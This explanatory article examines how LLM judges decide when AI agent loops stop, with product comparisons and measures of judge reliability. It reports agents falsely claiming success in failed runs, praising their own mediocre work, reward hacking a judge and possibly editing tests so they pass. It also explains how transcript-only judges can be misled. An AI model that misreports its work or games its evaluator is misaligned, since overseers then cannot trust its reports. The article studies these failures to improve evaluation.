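# Using an LLM judge to decide when an agent loop stops

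## The agent loop, the judge and the decision to stop

In an agent loop, a language model works on a task in repeated rounds, each building on the last, until something ends the loop. In each round the model, called the worker, produces or revises a draft, which is then checked. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide from the team behind the coding tool Claude Code, defines loops as agents "repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met".

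A language model has no built-in marker of when a piece of work is complete, so it will keep producing revisions as long as it is asked to. Each revision takes time and computing, and sometimes makes a good draft worse. Every loop therefore needs a stopping rule. In one widespread design, a second language model, the judge, scores each draft against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The score determines whether the worker model revises again or the loop ends.

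### What can end a loop

The simplest rule is to stop when the worker reports that it has finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the final state of a database with the correct one. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with the agent telling the customer that the job was done. This happened in nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of those in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, the paper looked only at agent designs that sometimes admit failure, and 76% of the failed runs with an explicit status still had the status "success". These percentages cover only failed runs. Since 8,146 of the tau2-bench runs succeeded, a claim of completion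 was probably true far more often than not, but a false claim reads the same as a true one.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which an agent edited the signup pages of a web application and a simulator it could not reach counted how many visitors signed up. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups stayed flat or fell in 56% of them. Because the agent made the same claim every round, its claims gave no information about when to stop.

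An iteration cap stops the loop after a fixed maximum number of rounds, without anyone having to judge the output. The *Loop control* documentation for AI SDK, a programming toolkit for agents, warns that without a step limit an agent could run indefinitely or at significant cost. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a loop that checks several signals in order of cost and ends with a fail-safe clause that depends on none of them. The proof that the loop terminates relies on that clause. But a cap doesn't take quality into account, so when a loop stops after five rounds, the draft may have been ready since round two or may be beyond repair.

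Ordinary code can also do the checking. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a loop works on a home page until the page scores at least 90 in Lighthouse, a tool that scores web pages, or until it has made five tries. A deterministic check like this does not depend on a model's opinion, and there is little reason to use anything else when it covers the whole requirement. Often it covers only part of the requirement. For example, a script can confirm that a quotation appears on a web page, but it has no good way to establish that the quotation supports the sentence next to it.

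That leaves a person or a judge to decide when to stop. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents that pause for human feedback at checkpoints. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) reports running five to ten agents a day and keeping a closer watch on those working on complex problems, where they may well make mistakes, or on sensitive matters such as authentication, security or finance. Osmani once nearly published a batch of agent-written changes after reading the research behind them but not the changes themselves, which would have added a lot of complexity for little gain. A person knows what the work is for but cannot read every draft from ten agents. A judge is useful when the criteria can only be checked by reading the work and no person is free to do that in every round. Designers usually pair the judge with a cap.

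### The basic loop and a running example

The whole mechanism fits in eight lines:

```
draft = worker(task)
for round in 1 .. cap:
    verdict = judge(draft, rubric)
    if verdict.score >= passing_score:
        return draft, "accepted"
    if round < cap:
        draft = worker(task, draft, verdict.feedback)
return draft, "cap reached"
```

The verdict is whatever the judge returns to the loop: a score, a pass or fail, or a label such as "needs revision", usually with reasons. The passing score is the lowest score at which the loop accepts the draft and stops. If the loop runs out of rounds, the last line returns a draft that the judge has just rejected. The sample code in Spring AI's *LLM Response Evaluation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, a guide for Java programmers, does this. Its judge rates answers from 1 to 4, and the demonstration requires a 4 and allows 15 retries. After the last retry,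 the program logs a warning and returns the answer anyway.

One concrete case will serve throughout. A company wants a one-page market brief, with sources, on public fast charging for electric cars in the United States, and gives the job to an agent. The rubric has 12 criteria:

- Seven concern content. The brief must give a range for the cost of a charging station, a figure for demand charges (the fees utilities levy on peak power use), the utilisation at which a station breaks even, a named subsidy programme, one operator's profit or loss from its most recent annual or quarterly report, a source that doubts the economics, and a split between hardware and installation costs.
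- Three concern the citations: every link opens, every quotation appears word for word on the page, and every quotation supports its claim.
- Two concern form: every factual claim has a footnote, and there are at most six sources.

The judge awards one point per criterion, so a draft scores between 0 and 12.

Nowicki and Bhat (2026) ran almost exactly this loop in *Outcomes*, a tutorial for an Anthropic product, and printed every verdict. Their judge graded the content and the citations, and the two rules on form were instructions to the worker. The first draft met five of the seven content criteria. It described demand charges without a number and took the operator's loss from a news site. The worker added a figure of $20 per kilowatt and found a document on the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The judge sent the brief back again because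 the document was a press release the company had filed with the SEC, and the rubric required the report itself. The third draft cited the annual accounts, and the judge passed it. The run took 13 minutes.

### Origins, 2023 to 2024

The design predates the products that now use it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, March 2023) had one model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, for at most four rounds. A function, `stop(feedback, t)`, ended the loop either at a set round or when the feedback contained a stopping indicator, such as a score. Across seven tasks, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among the models, the loop beat a single attempt by about 20 percentage points on average. It gained almost nothing on mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although only about 75% of its first answers were correct.

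The same month, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) split the work among an actor, an evaluator and a model that turned each failure into a written lesson for the next attempt. The loop ran until the evaluator judged the result correct. For programming tasks, the evaluator was a set of tests that the model had written itself, so the quality of the check depended on how well the model chose what to test. On two benchmarks of Python problems, accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval and fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP.

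The word "judge" comes from a different line of work. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wanted a cheap substitute for the people who compare chatbots' answers. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* joined the two lines under the name evaluator-optimizer, in which one model call generates a response and another evaluates it and returns feedback, in a loop. The post gives two signs that a task suits the pattern: responses demonstrably improve when a human explains what is wrong, and a model can provide that kind of feedback. Anthropic's accompanying code, *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), repeats until the judge returns "PASS" and has no cap on iterations, though the post mentions such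 a cap as a common safeguard.

Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* later listed the evaluator-optimizer among the three workflows the company sees most often in production. Both Anthropic and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, now offer the loop ready-made. The judge has changed more than the loop has. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a type of judge that runs its own checks, such as retrieving a document or inspecting files, and bases its verdict on what it finds. The judge that opened every link in the charging brief is of this type.

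### Two jobs, two errors

Each verdict either stops the loop or gives the worker instructions for the next draft. Shinn and colleagues tested these functions separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems. A single attempt solved 60%. With written reflections but no tests, accuracy fell to 52% because nothing ended the loop early and the model went on making harmful edits. Tests without reflections left accuracy at 60%, and using both raised it to 68%.

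How much specific feedback helps seems to depend on the task. Madaan and colleagues compared specific comments with generic ones and with none. In reversing the sentiment of a text, the success rate was 43% with specific comments, 31% with generic ones and zero with none. In speeding up code, it fell only from 27.5% with specific comments to 24.8% with none. Park and Choi found hardly any effect. In one arm of their experiment, the loop accepted a change only if simulated signups had actually risen, and replacing the detailed figures with a bare accept or reject lowered the average result from 113 to 110. Their pilot was small, but it suggests that a correct stop signal can provide most of the benefit without detailed feedback.

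The signal can be wrong in two ways. In a false accept, the judge passes a draft that does not meet the real requirement. Nowicki and Bhat's loop ended on a false accept by the letter of its own rubric, which called for the operator's most recent annual or quarterly report. The accepted brief, from a run in May 2026, cites the accounts for 2024. Listed American companies report every quarter, so later filings must have existed. The quotation supporting the loss of $126.7 million is also only a table heading and does not contain the figure. The judge had twice caught the wrong kind of document but missed the wrong year. Spring AI's demonstration is a starker case, because its tool invents the temperature in Paris by picking one of three numbers at random. The judge rejects −255 °C and then passes 15 °C as "realistic weather data", although that figure is also invented.

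A false reject is the opposite error, in which the judge sends back a draft that meets the real requirement. Anthropic's 2024 code sample probably contains one. The task was to write a small data structure with three constant-time operations. The judge found the first answer generally correct and fast enough, but still returned "needs improvement" because it lacked type hints, documentation and error handling, which the user had not requested. However, the judge's instructions listed style among the criteria and allowed a pass only if the judge had no further suggestions, which is rarely true of a language model. Whether the rejection was an error depends on what the user really needed, which the rubric only attempts to describe.

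A false accept does more harm than a false reject. Nowicki and Bhat note that a judge that is too strict adds a round, while one that is too lenient ends the loop with the bad version in place. Shinn and colleagues also preferred false rejects, since the worker may recognize that the criticism is mistaken and leave the draft alone. They attributed their poor result on MBPP to false accepts. On that benchmark, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval.

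Making the judge stricter does not solve the problem. Park and Choi gave a strong model the full text of each change, told it to demand evidence and made rejection the default. Even with these instructions, 44% of the changes it accepted reduced signups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. That judge ruled on single changes rather than a finished product, but a judge deciding when to stop a loop can make the same two errors of accepting bad work and rejecting good work.

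### Measuring and steering

Zheng and colleagues used their judge to measure chatbot performance, ranking the chatbots by comparing answers they had already given. Errors in that setting distort the reported results, though they can cancel out. If a judge scores 500 finished market briefs, wrongly passing 20 and wrongly failing another 20, the pass rate is still exactly right, and anyone who doubts it can have people regrade a sample.

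When the same judge runs inside the loop, its errors no longer cancel. Twenty readers receive a defective brief marked as accepted, and twenty sound briefs go back for revision with comments describing faults they do not have. The worker acts on those comments and may replace a good source with a worse one or cut a correct figure. The next draft is then partly a result of the judge's own mistake. High agreement with human graders on finished answers is therefore not enough to show that a judge is fit to run a loop.

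Repetition makes the problem worse because the loop keeps submitting drafts until one passes, so a flawed draft that fails in round one gets another chance in round two. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that an evaluator that is occasionally wrong can be a useful component, but not when it has the final word over a process that runs thousands of times, because that process will find the evaluator's errors and build on them. This is reward hacking of the judge, in which the score rises without a matching gain in quality. A brief that goes through three to five rounds gives the loop far fewer chances to exploit the judge's errors than thousands of iterations would, but a single false accept is still enough to end the loop.

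## What the judge sees and what its verdict does

In the eight-line loop, the judge receives a draft and a rubric and returns a score. In real products, some judges open the finished files, while others read only the conversation in which the worker describes them. The verdict may be 1 or 0, or one of several labels, some of which end the loop without accepting the draft. Four products cover most of this range: Anthropic's outcomes, the `/goal` command in Claude Code, the Goals feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and LangChain's RubricMiddleware.

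### The evidence that reaches the judge

Outcomes, which produced the charging brief, is part of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. The developer describes the deliverable for the worker and writes a rubric for the judge. After each draft, the platform starts a new judge in its own context window, the text a model can take into account at once. The judge sees the rubric and the draft but none of the worker's reasoning. Nowicki and Bhat explain that it also has the worker's tools, so it can fetch a cited page and search it for the quotation. The judge scores each criterion separately, so Anthropic's *Define outcomes* recommends concrete criteria, such as a price column with numeric values, over vague ones like "The data looks good", which produce noisy scores.

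A judge with tools may still not use them. Nowicki and Bhat say the default failure is a judge that approves everything. If the rubric's only criterion is that the brief covers demand charges, the judge can find a paragraph on them and pass the brief without opening a source. Their rubric requires a figure instead. It also forbids the judge to confirm a quotation using a copy of the page on another site, because otherwise the worker can replace a dead link with a scraped copy and still pass.

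Claude Code's `/goal` gives its judge much less. The user types a condition of up to 4,000 characters, such as "all tests in test/auth pass", and the worker starts. Each time the worker ends a turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default Anthropic's Haiku. This judge doesn't call tools or open files, so Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* advises users to choose conditions that the worker's own output can demonstrate. This limited check costs very little compared with the work itself, so Claude Code can run it after almost every turn, skipping it only while background tasks are still running.

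RubricMiddleware is a component that developers can add to an agent built with LangChain. It runs when the worker replies without calling another tool, which is when the worker would otherwise finish. By default, the judge reads only the transcript, but developers can also give it tools. In the example in LangChain's *Grading rubrics*, the judge has a tool that runs four tests on a Python function.

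One of those tests shows that a judge's tools can also mislead it. The task is to return the repeated elements of a list "in the order they first appear". For the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 1, the natural answer is 1, 2. The test accepts only 2, 1, the order in which the elements are first repeated. A judge that relied on this test would send back a function that followed the instruction as written.

### When the transcript is wrong

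A judge that cannot open anything has to rely on the transcript, which contains the worker's own statements and the output of its tools. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, the manual for a similar command in the Hermes agent, describes a judge that sees even less. It receives only the goal, roughly the last four kilobytes of the agent's latest reply, and a list of the agent's programs still running in the background. In the manual's example, the user asks for four small files, one per turn. After the fourth turn, the agent replies that all four exist, and the judge declares the goal achieved. That reply is the judge's only evidence for the first three files. If one of them had disappeared, the agent could have written the same reply, and the judge would have had no reason to reject it.

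A judge that sees the whole conversation would at least find the commands that created the files. But genuine tool output can mislead it too. Suppose a coding agent runs the tests, sees them pass, changes one more file and ends its turn. The transcript now contains a real passing result for an earlier version of the code. A result can also cover less than it seems to. VentureBeat describes a code migration in which the agent never compiled several of the pieces, but the pipeline still passed, and a judge reading the transcript would have seen that pass. The gap took days to discover.

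In the charging brief, the judge noticed that the document cited in the second draft was a press release. A judge could not have known this from a summary such as "added the net loss from the SEC filing". Someone reading only the brief could have caught the problem if they knew that "8-K EX-99.1", the worker's label for the document in its list of sources, identifies an exhibit to a current report. But the judge had to fetch the page to check that the link opened and that the quotation matched.

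Under LangChain's default instructions, the judge must treat everything in the transcript as "untrusted observation", so it should not obey a sentence in the draft that orders it to pass the draft. This helps against planted instructions but not against a false report that the tests passed, because such a report contains no instruction.

Users can narrow the gap by making the worker show its evidence. Anthropic suggests stating the check in the condition, for example that `npm test` must exit with code 0, and naming anything that must not change, such as the other test files. The judge can then look for the command's output. But if the worker never prints a list of changed files, the judge cannot check whether the worker edited a test to make it pass.

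### What each verdict triggers

The four products use different verdict labels, but each label has one of three effects: the loop ends with the work accepted, the worker goes back to work, or the loop ends or is suspended without acceptance.

| Product | Accepts and stops | Continues | Stops without accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | `satisfied` | `needs_revision` | `max_iterations_reached`, `failed`, `interrupted` |
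| Claude Code's `/goal` | met | not yet met | impossible |
| Codex Goals | complete | the goal stays active | blocked, paused, budget-limited |
| RubricMiddleware | `satisfied` | `needs_revision` | `max_iterations_reached`, `failed`, `grader_error` |

A verdict to continue includes feedback for the next draft. RubricMiddleware's data format requires the judge to describe the gap whenever it fails a criterion. The middleware inserts this feedback into the conversation as a user message, because models follow that role most reliably, and tags it so that other software can distinguish it from a real user's words.

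In outcomes and RubricMiddleware, `failed` means that the judge could not apply the rubric. Nowicki and Bhat give the example of a description that asks for text in the chat while the rubric grades a file. Revising the work can't fix that mismatch, so the loop stops at once. "Impossible" in Claude Code is broader and means that the condition can never hold. VentureBeat's article from May 2026 mentions only two decisions, done and not done, so Anthropic appears to have added the third later. It keeps the loop from pursuing an unreachable goal, but it also adds another way to stop too early, since a worker that wrongly reports that the goal is unreachable may convince a judge that has seen nothing else.

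The products also differ in how firmly they limit the number of rounds. Outcomes allows 3 iterations by default and at most 20. RubricMiddleware also defaults to 3 but accepts any positive number. Claude Code's `/goal` has no numerical setting, so a user who wants a limit adds a phrase such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. The worker then reports its progress against that limit, and the judge rules on the report. Unlike an ordinary iteration cap, this limit depends on a model's reading of the transcript. Claude Code does have one mechanical safeguard, which stops the loop if the worker keeps answering the judge for several turns without using a tool, and returns control to the user with the goal still set.

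When a loop stops without the judge accepting the work, someone has to notice. Outcomes reports `max_iterations_reached` and gives the worker one last turn to acknowledge it, with no further evaluation. RubricMiddleware leaves the worker's last message unchanged, and LangChain's *RubricMiddleware* directs developers to a separate status field if their program needs to treat rejected work differently. LangChain's example doesn't check that field and prints the last message, so its user would see the same kind of output whether the judge had accepted the function or the loop had run out of rounds. By contrast, the company Every uses outcomes in its writing agent, Spiral, which returns only drafts that meet the required standard, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026).

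### In Codex, the worker decides

Codex Goals has no separate judge. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026), written at the feature's launch on 30 April, describes it as a loop that continues until Codex decides the goal is complete or uses up a budget of tokens, the units of text that models process. Anthropic's version followed within days. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the two companies had shipped the same command but made opposite choices about who may declare the work done.

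In Codex, the model declares a goal complete by calling a tool. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) describes three tools that the original code gave the model: one to create a goal, one to read its state and one to mark it complete. The user or the system controls pausing, resuming and budget limits. If the goal is still active after a turn, Codex can start another turn with a prompt that restates the objective. According to OpenAI's May 2026 guide, this prompt requires an audit, in which the model compares the objective with concrete evidence such as test results, changed files or benchmark output. The same model does the audit and judges the result. If a continuation turn uses no tools, Codex doesn't automatically start another, which prevents a loop of empty replies.

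A reasonable argument for this design is that the worker has more evidence than a small model reading a transcript, because it has the files, the tools and the full history. OpenAI's guide describes a goal to reproduce the results of *Deep Hedging*, a paper on neural trading strategies. Codex rebuilt the pricing and hedging mechanics and trained new versions of the models, but the original random seeds and training data were unavailable. The final report described the result as a partial and approximate reproduction. The goal included an instruction to distinguish between confirmed results, approximations and blocked claims, which probably made it easier for the model to stop without claiming too much. But this is a single example chosen by the vendor, so it doesn't show how often the audit fails.

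The arrangement has changed little since. In June 2026, 60ke's source-code analysis, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, found that the model could by then mark a goal complete or blocked. In July, *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) still defined an achieved goal as one that the agent had assessed as met. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no separate judge for goals in its notes from late October to 18 November. Users can attach their own evaluators, as VentureBeat notes, but by default the worker decides whether the goal is met.

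The worker and the judge in Codex also share one text. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the goal is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. Nowicki and Bhat recommend always making the rubric more specific than the task. In their charging brief, the task mentioned only "named-operator economics", which the news article in the first draft would have satisfied. A Codex user can write the rubric's extra detail into the goal, but has to think of it before the work begins.

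OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says that Codex stops when it is confident it has reached the stopping condition, and that users can leave a goal running in the background without monitoring it. This advice is sensible when a test suite covers the requirement but optimistic for other work, since Advani found that agents often reported success in runs that had failed.

### Four meanings of "independent"

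When the judge in outcomes returns its feedback, the platform introduces it to the worker with the words "An independent grader found". Independence can mean at least four things, and a product may have one without the others:

- **A fresh context.** The judge starts without the worker's reasoning, so it does not begin from the assumptions that led the worker astray.
- **A different model.** Two models are less likely to share the same gaps in knowledge, and a judge from another family avoids self-preference, the tendency to favour one's own kind of output.
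- **Its own access to files and tools.** The judge can discover that the worker's account is false.
- **No stake in the result.** The judge's only task is to rule on the draft. A worker that rules on its own draft has also received instructions to finish it.

| Product | Fresh context | Different model | Own access to files and tools | No stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
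| Claude Code's `/goal` | Partly: a new model reads the worker's conversation | Usually, Haiku by default | No | Yes |
| Codex Goals | No | No | Yes, as the worker | No |
| RubricMiddleware | Partly: a new agent reads the transcript | The developer chooses | Only if the developer adds tools | Yes |

Outcomes and `/goal`, which come from the same company, have almost opposite strengths. The judge in outcomes can check any claim in the charging brief, but it runs on the same model as the worker. If that model wrongly counts a certain kind of filing as an annual report, both may make the mistake. The judge in `/goal` is usually a different model, but all its evidence comes from the worker's conversation. For research or code, access to the evidence seems more valuable than a different model, because even a very capable judge cannot detect a failed test that the transcript leaves out.

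RubricMiddleware can resemble either one, depending on its settings. According to LangChain's documentation, developers often choose a smaller or cheaper model for the judge. In its own coding agent, LangChain gives the judge verification tools and lets it run on the same model as the worker. Knowing that a judge is "separate" is therefore not very informative without knowing its configuration.

A separate judge has no stake in the work, but it can still be too lenient. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which one agent wrote software and another tested it. Agents that assessed their own work tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre. The separate judge was lenient too. In early runs it found real problems, then concluded that they did not matter and approved the work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran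 read the judge's logs, found verdicts that a person would have decided differently and rewrote its instructions. Separation was useful because correcting the judge in this way proved far easier than making the worker critical of its own output.

### When the grading itself fails

When a judge times out, returns text that the program cannot parse, or never receives a rubric, the loop must still accept or reject the draft. A check that accepts the draft in these cases fails open, and one that rejects it fails closed.

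Letta's *Rubric Graders* describes a grading system that fails closed. The system is part of a suite for testing agents offline, so no worker is waiting for the verdict. If the judge returns invalid data or omits a required field, the answer receives a score of 0.0 and an error message. This prevents bad answers from passing because of a grading error, but it also penalizes good ones. If twenty answers each deserve 0.80 and grading fails on two of them, the average falls to 0.72. That is below the threshold of 0.75 in one of Letta's examples, so the agent fails because of the grading errors. In a running loop, the same rule would send a good draft back for revision with a software error as its only feedback.

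LangChain distinguishes the two kinds of failure. `failed` means the judge found the rubric unusable, and `grader_error` means the judge itself hit an error, such as a timeout or missing credentials. Either status ends the loop without giving the draft a false score. The surrounding program can then fail closed by checking the status and withholding the draft, but it fails open if it only prints the last message, as LangChain's example does.

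Mastra, a framework for building agents, makes the opposite choice to Letta when the rubric is missing. Its judge returns 1 if the draft meets every required criterion and 0 otherwise, and the loop ends on a 1. The developer can fix the rubric in advance or supply a new one with each run. If the scorer finds no rubric, it returns 1 and, in the words of Mastra's *Rubric scorer*, "doesn't gate the loop". Developers can therefore attach the scorer everywhere and supply a rubric only where they need one. But if a programmer misspells the field that holds the rubric for the charging brief, the first draft passes with the same score as one that met every criterion. LangChain's middleware also lets work through when it receives no rubric, but it doesn't run at all, so it records no passing verdict.

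If the judge in Hermes breaks down, the agent treats the verdict as "continue". Nous Research calls this "fail-open" because a broken judge never blocks progress. For accepting a draft, however, the rule fails closed, since no draft counts as finished until a working judge has approved it. If the judge stays broken, an agent that finished in its second turn keeps working needlessly until it has used up its budget, which is 20 turns by default.

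When a worker's turn fails, Claude Code clears the goal if the account has run out of credit or the model is unavailable, but leaves it active after a rate limit or an overloaded server, since those problems are likely to pass. A similar division would suit the judge's failures. A temporary fault should be retried, as LangChain's coding agent already does with the judge's model call. If the fault persists, the safest result is to stop, report that the draft hasn't been graded and withhold it, because a false accept is the more harmful error. However, a user who needs a rough draft by noon might reasonably prefer the ungraded one.

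### What a separate judge adds

Anthropic published the most prominent figures for a product of this kind in its announcement of 19 May 2026. In the company's tests, the success rate was up to 10 points higher with outcomes than with a standard prompting loop, and the hardest tasks improved most. On internal file-generation benchmarks, task success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations.

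The announcement leaves out most of the information needed to interpret these numbers. It doesn't give the number of tasks or the starting success rates, and "up to" describes only the best case. The percentages could be relative or absolute. If the starting rate were 50%, a relative gain of 8.4% would bring it to 54.2%, and a gain of 8.4 points to 58.4%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the standard loop was allowed as many rounds or as much computing as the loop with the judge, so some of the improvement could come from extra attempts.

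The announcement also doesn't identify who or what scored the results. If people or deterministic checks did, the figures measure better work. But if a model scored them with a rubric much like the one in the loop, the system had been revising its drafts to meet much the same criteria later used to score them. Some improvement could still be real, but the size of the gain would be hard to trust.

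It is also unclear whether the worker in the comparison had the rubric. Nowicki and Bhat acknowledge that putting the criteria in the worker's prompt helps it aim better. Rajasekaran saw this effect when generating web designs. With the criteria in the prompt, even the first versions, produced before any feedback from the judge, were noticeably better than those from a model without the criteria. Part of the 10 points may therefore come from writing the requirements down. A fair test would give both workers the same rubric and budget, and let only one revise in response to a judge.

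In Rajasekaran's account of long-running coding, the judge operated a live application through Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser, and tested the application's features, API and database. Each criterion had a minimum score, and the work went back if any score fell below its minimum. Before each stage, the worker and the judge agreed on what "done" would mean. One stage of a program for making video games had 27 criteria.

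Rajasekaran also gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent. The game maker it built looked plausible, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The full system's version worked, with some rough edges, and cost more than 20 times as much. This was a single comparison, and the full system also had a planning agent, which expanded the request into 16 features, so the difference cannot be due to the judge alone.

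The judge's contribution is clearer in a later run, which built a music production program in about four hours for $124. In the first round, the judge reported that users could not move clips along the timeline. In the second, it found that the recording button switched on and off without capturing any sound. A transcript could easily have listed recording as finished. The judge could not hear the music, so it was of little help with how the music sounded.

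Developers at the coding tool Cursor used a judge for much larger projects. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes hundreds of agents that worked on a web browser for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Planning agents created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Each new cycle started fresh, which kept agents from getting stuck on one approach. Lin says the whole arrangement solved most of the coordination problems, but gives no error rate for the judge and says agents occasionally ran for far too long. The team also removed a separate agent that handled quality control and merge conflicts because it caused more bottlenecks than it resolved.

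How often a judge is worth running depends on how capable the worker is. When the worker was Claude Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran's judge graded every stage and found significant problems throughout. With the more capable Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran moved the judge to the end of the build because the worker could handle many of the tasks reliably without it. The judge was unnecessary overhead on those tasks, but it still caught missing features in the hardest parts of the work.

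## How reliable the judge's scores are

Suppose the judge gives the charging brief 9 points out of 12 in round two and 10 in round three. The extra point may mean that the brief improved, or the judge may have scored the same quality differently the second time. Nor does a 10 from the judge mean that an analyst would have given a 10. Reliability therefore covers three separate properties:

- **Repeatability:** the judge gives the same draft the same score when it scores it again.
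- **Absolute agreement:** the judge's score matches the one an expert would give.
- **Agreement on ranking:** the judge puts drafts in the same order as an expert would, whatever the numbers.

A judge can have one property without the others. One that gave every draft an 8 would be perfectly repeatable and of no use.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure, exact match, is the share of drafts to which two raters give the same score. It looks better than it should when most drafts get the same verdict. If a judge and an expert each pass 90% of briefs, they will agree on 82% of them even if both choose at random. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

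```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

In this example, an exact match of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two sets of ratings. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the scores and equals 1 when two raters rank every draft identically. Lin's concordance, named after the statistician Lawrence Lin, also penalises differences in level and spread:

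```
concordance = 2 × covariance
              / (judge's variance + expert's variance + (difference in means)²)
```

Suppose an expert scores three rounds of the brief 6, 7 and 8, and the judge scores them 8, 9 and 10. The measures then disagree completely:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.125 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 1 |
| Lin's concordance | 0.25 |

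Whether this judge is good enough depends on how it is used. With a passing score of 9, it stops the loop at the second draft, which the expert rates at 7. A passing score works only if the judge's scores match the expert's, at least near the threshold. If the loop instead ran all three rounds and returned the best draft, the same judge would choose correctly, because it would only need to rank the drafts correctly.

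Ranking successive drafts is hard because round three may differ from round two by only one source and two sentences. Zheng and colleagues found high agreement between LLM judges and people in 2023, but they were comparing answers from different chatbots. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a judge can rank drafts of the same text, and no evidence that a score of 9 is accurate.

### How noise hides a small improvement

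Suppose repeated scores of one draft have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a 10-point scale, and a revision truly adds 0.3 points. If the judge scores each draft *n* times and the loop compares the averages, the probability that the revised draft comes out ahead is

```
P = Φ( d × √n / (s × √2) )
```

Here *d* is the true improvement, *s* is the standard deviation, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The √2 appears because both drafts' scores are noisy. With one score per draft, *P* is about 66%, so the loop misses a real improvement about a third of the time. Four scores per draft would raise *P* to about 80%, and about 15 scores per draft would raise it to 95%.

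This amount of noise is realistic. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score each of 977 Brazilian exam essays three times. When the same judge rescored the same essay, the standard deviation was about 43 points on a 1,000-point scale, or 0.43 on a 10-point scale.

The formula assumes independent, normally distributed errors, but real judges depart from both assumptions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) studied a loop that converts pictures of tables into HTML. The judge scored each draft three times on a 100-point scale at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, and 68.6% of drafts got the same score every time. Normally distributed errors of any real size would rarely produce so many identical scores. For these drafts, the second and third scores gave the loop no additional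 information.

The assumption that errors are independent matters more. A judge may make the same error each time it scores a particular draft, and averaging its scores doesn't remove that error. In Sunkavalli's data, the judges' lasting disagreements about particular essays had a standard deviation of about 59 points, larger than the noise between repeats. If each draft of the brief carried a separate error of that size, one score would show the 0.3-point improvement 61% of the time, and unlimited rescoring would raise this only to 64%. Successive drafts share most of their text and probably many of the judge's errors, so the real figure should be better, but four scores may still not reach 80%.

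Lowering the temperature makes a score more repeatable without making it more accurate. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 across five runs of identical judge prompts near temperature 0, but only 0.39 at 0.7. In Sunkavalli's experiment, the same change in temperature moved each judge's average by at most 9 points out of 1,000, so a harsh judge was about as harsh at either setting.

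A judge's scores are more consistent on some tasks, even when its sampling is random. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge scored each factual-list answer five times at temperature 0.7, and 86% to 90% of the 9,045 samples received the same score every time.

### Agreement with experts

Judges do best when each criterion covers one specific thing. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) tested 18 judges on 2,458 cases, each pairing one criterion with the work of a research or coding agent. Human annotators had decided whether the work met the criterion. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of satisfied criteria that the judge passes and the share of unsatisfied ones that it fails. The highest scores were 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding. Human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% when measured against the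 final agreed labels.

*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports a similar result. Three psychologists scored 100 agent runs without knowing which model had produced them or what the judge had decided. The judge's scores exactly matched theirs on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items.

These results are good, but Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that were ambiguous or that the available evidence could not settle, so a judge will probably be less accurate on an everyday rubric. Small error rates also add up over a whole rubric. If a judge had a 94.7% chance of ruling correctly on each of the brief's 12 criteria, and each ruling were independent, it would give a perfect brief full marks only 52% of the time. At 89.4%, it would do so 26% of the time.

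Peng and colleagues read the strongest models' mistakes and found two main kinds. Some judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, which leads to false accepts. Others added requirements that were not in the rubric, which leads to false rejects. The same model could lean either way. GPT-5.4, for example, was strict with coding agents and permissive with research reports.

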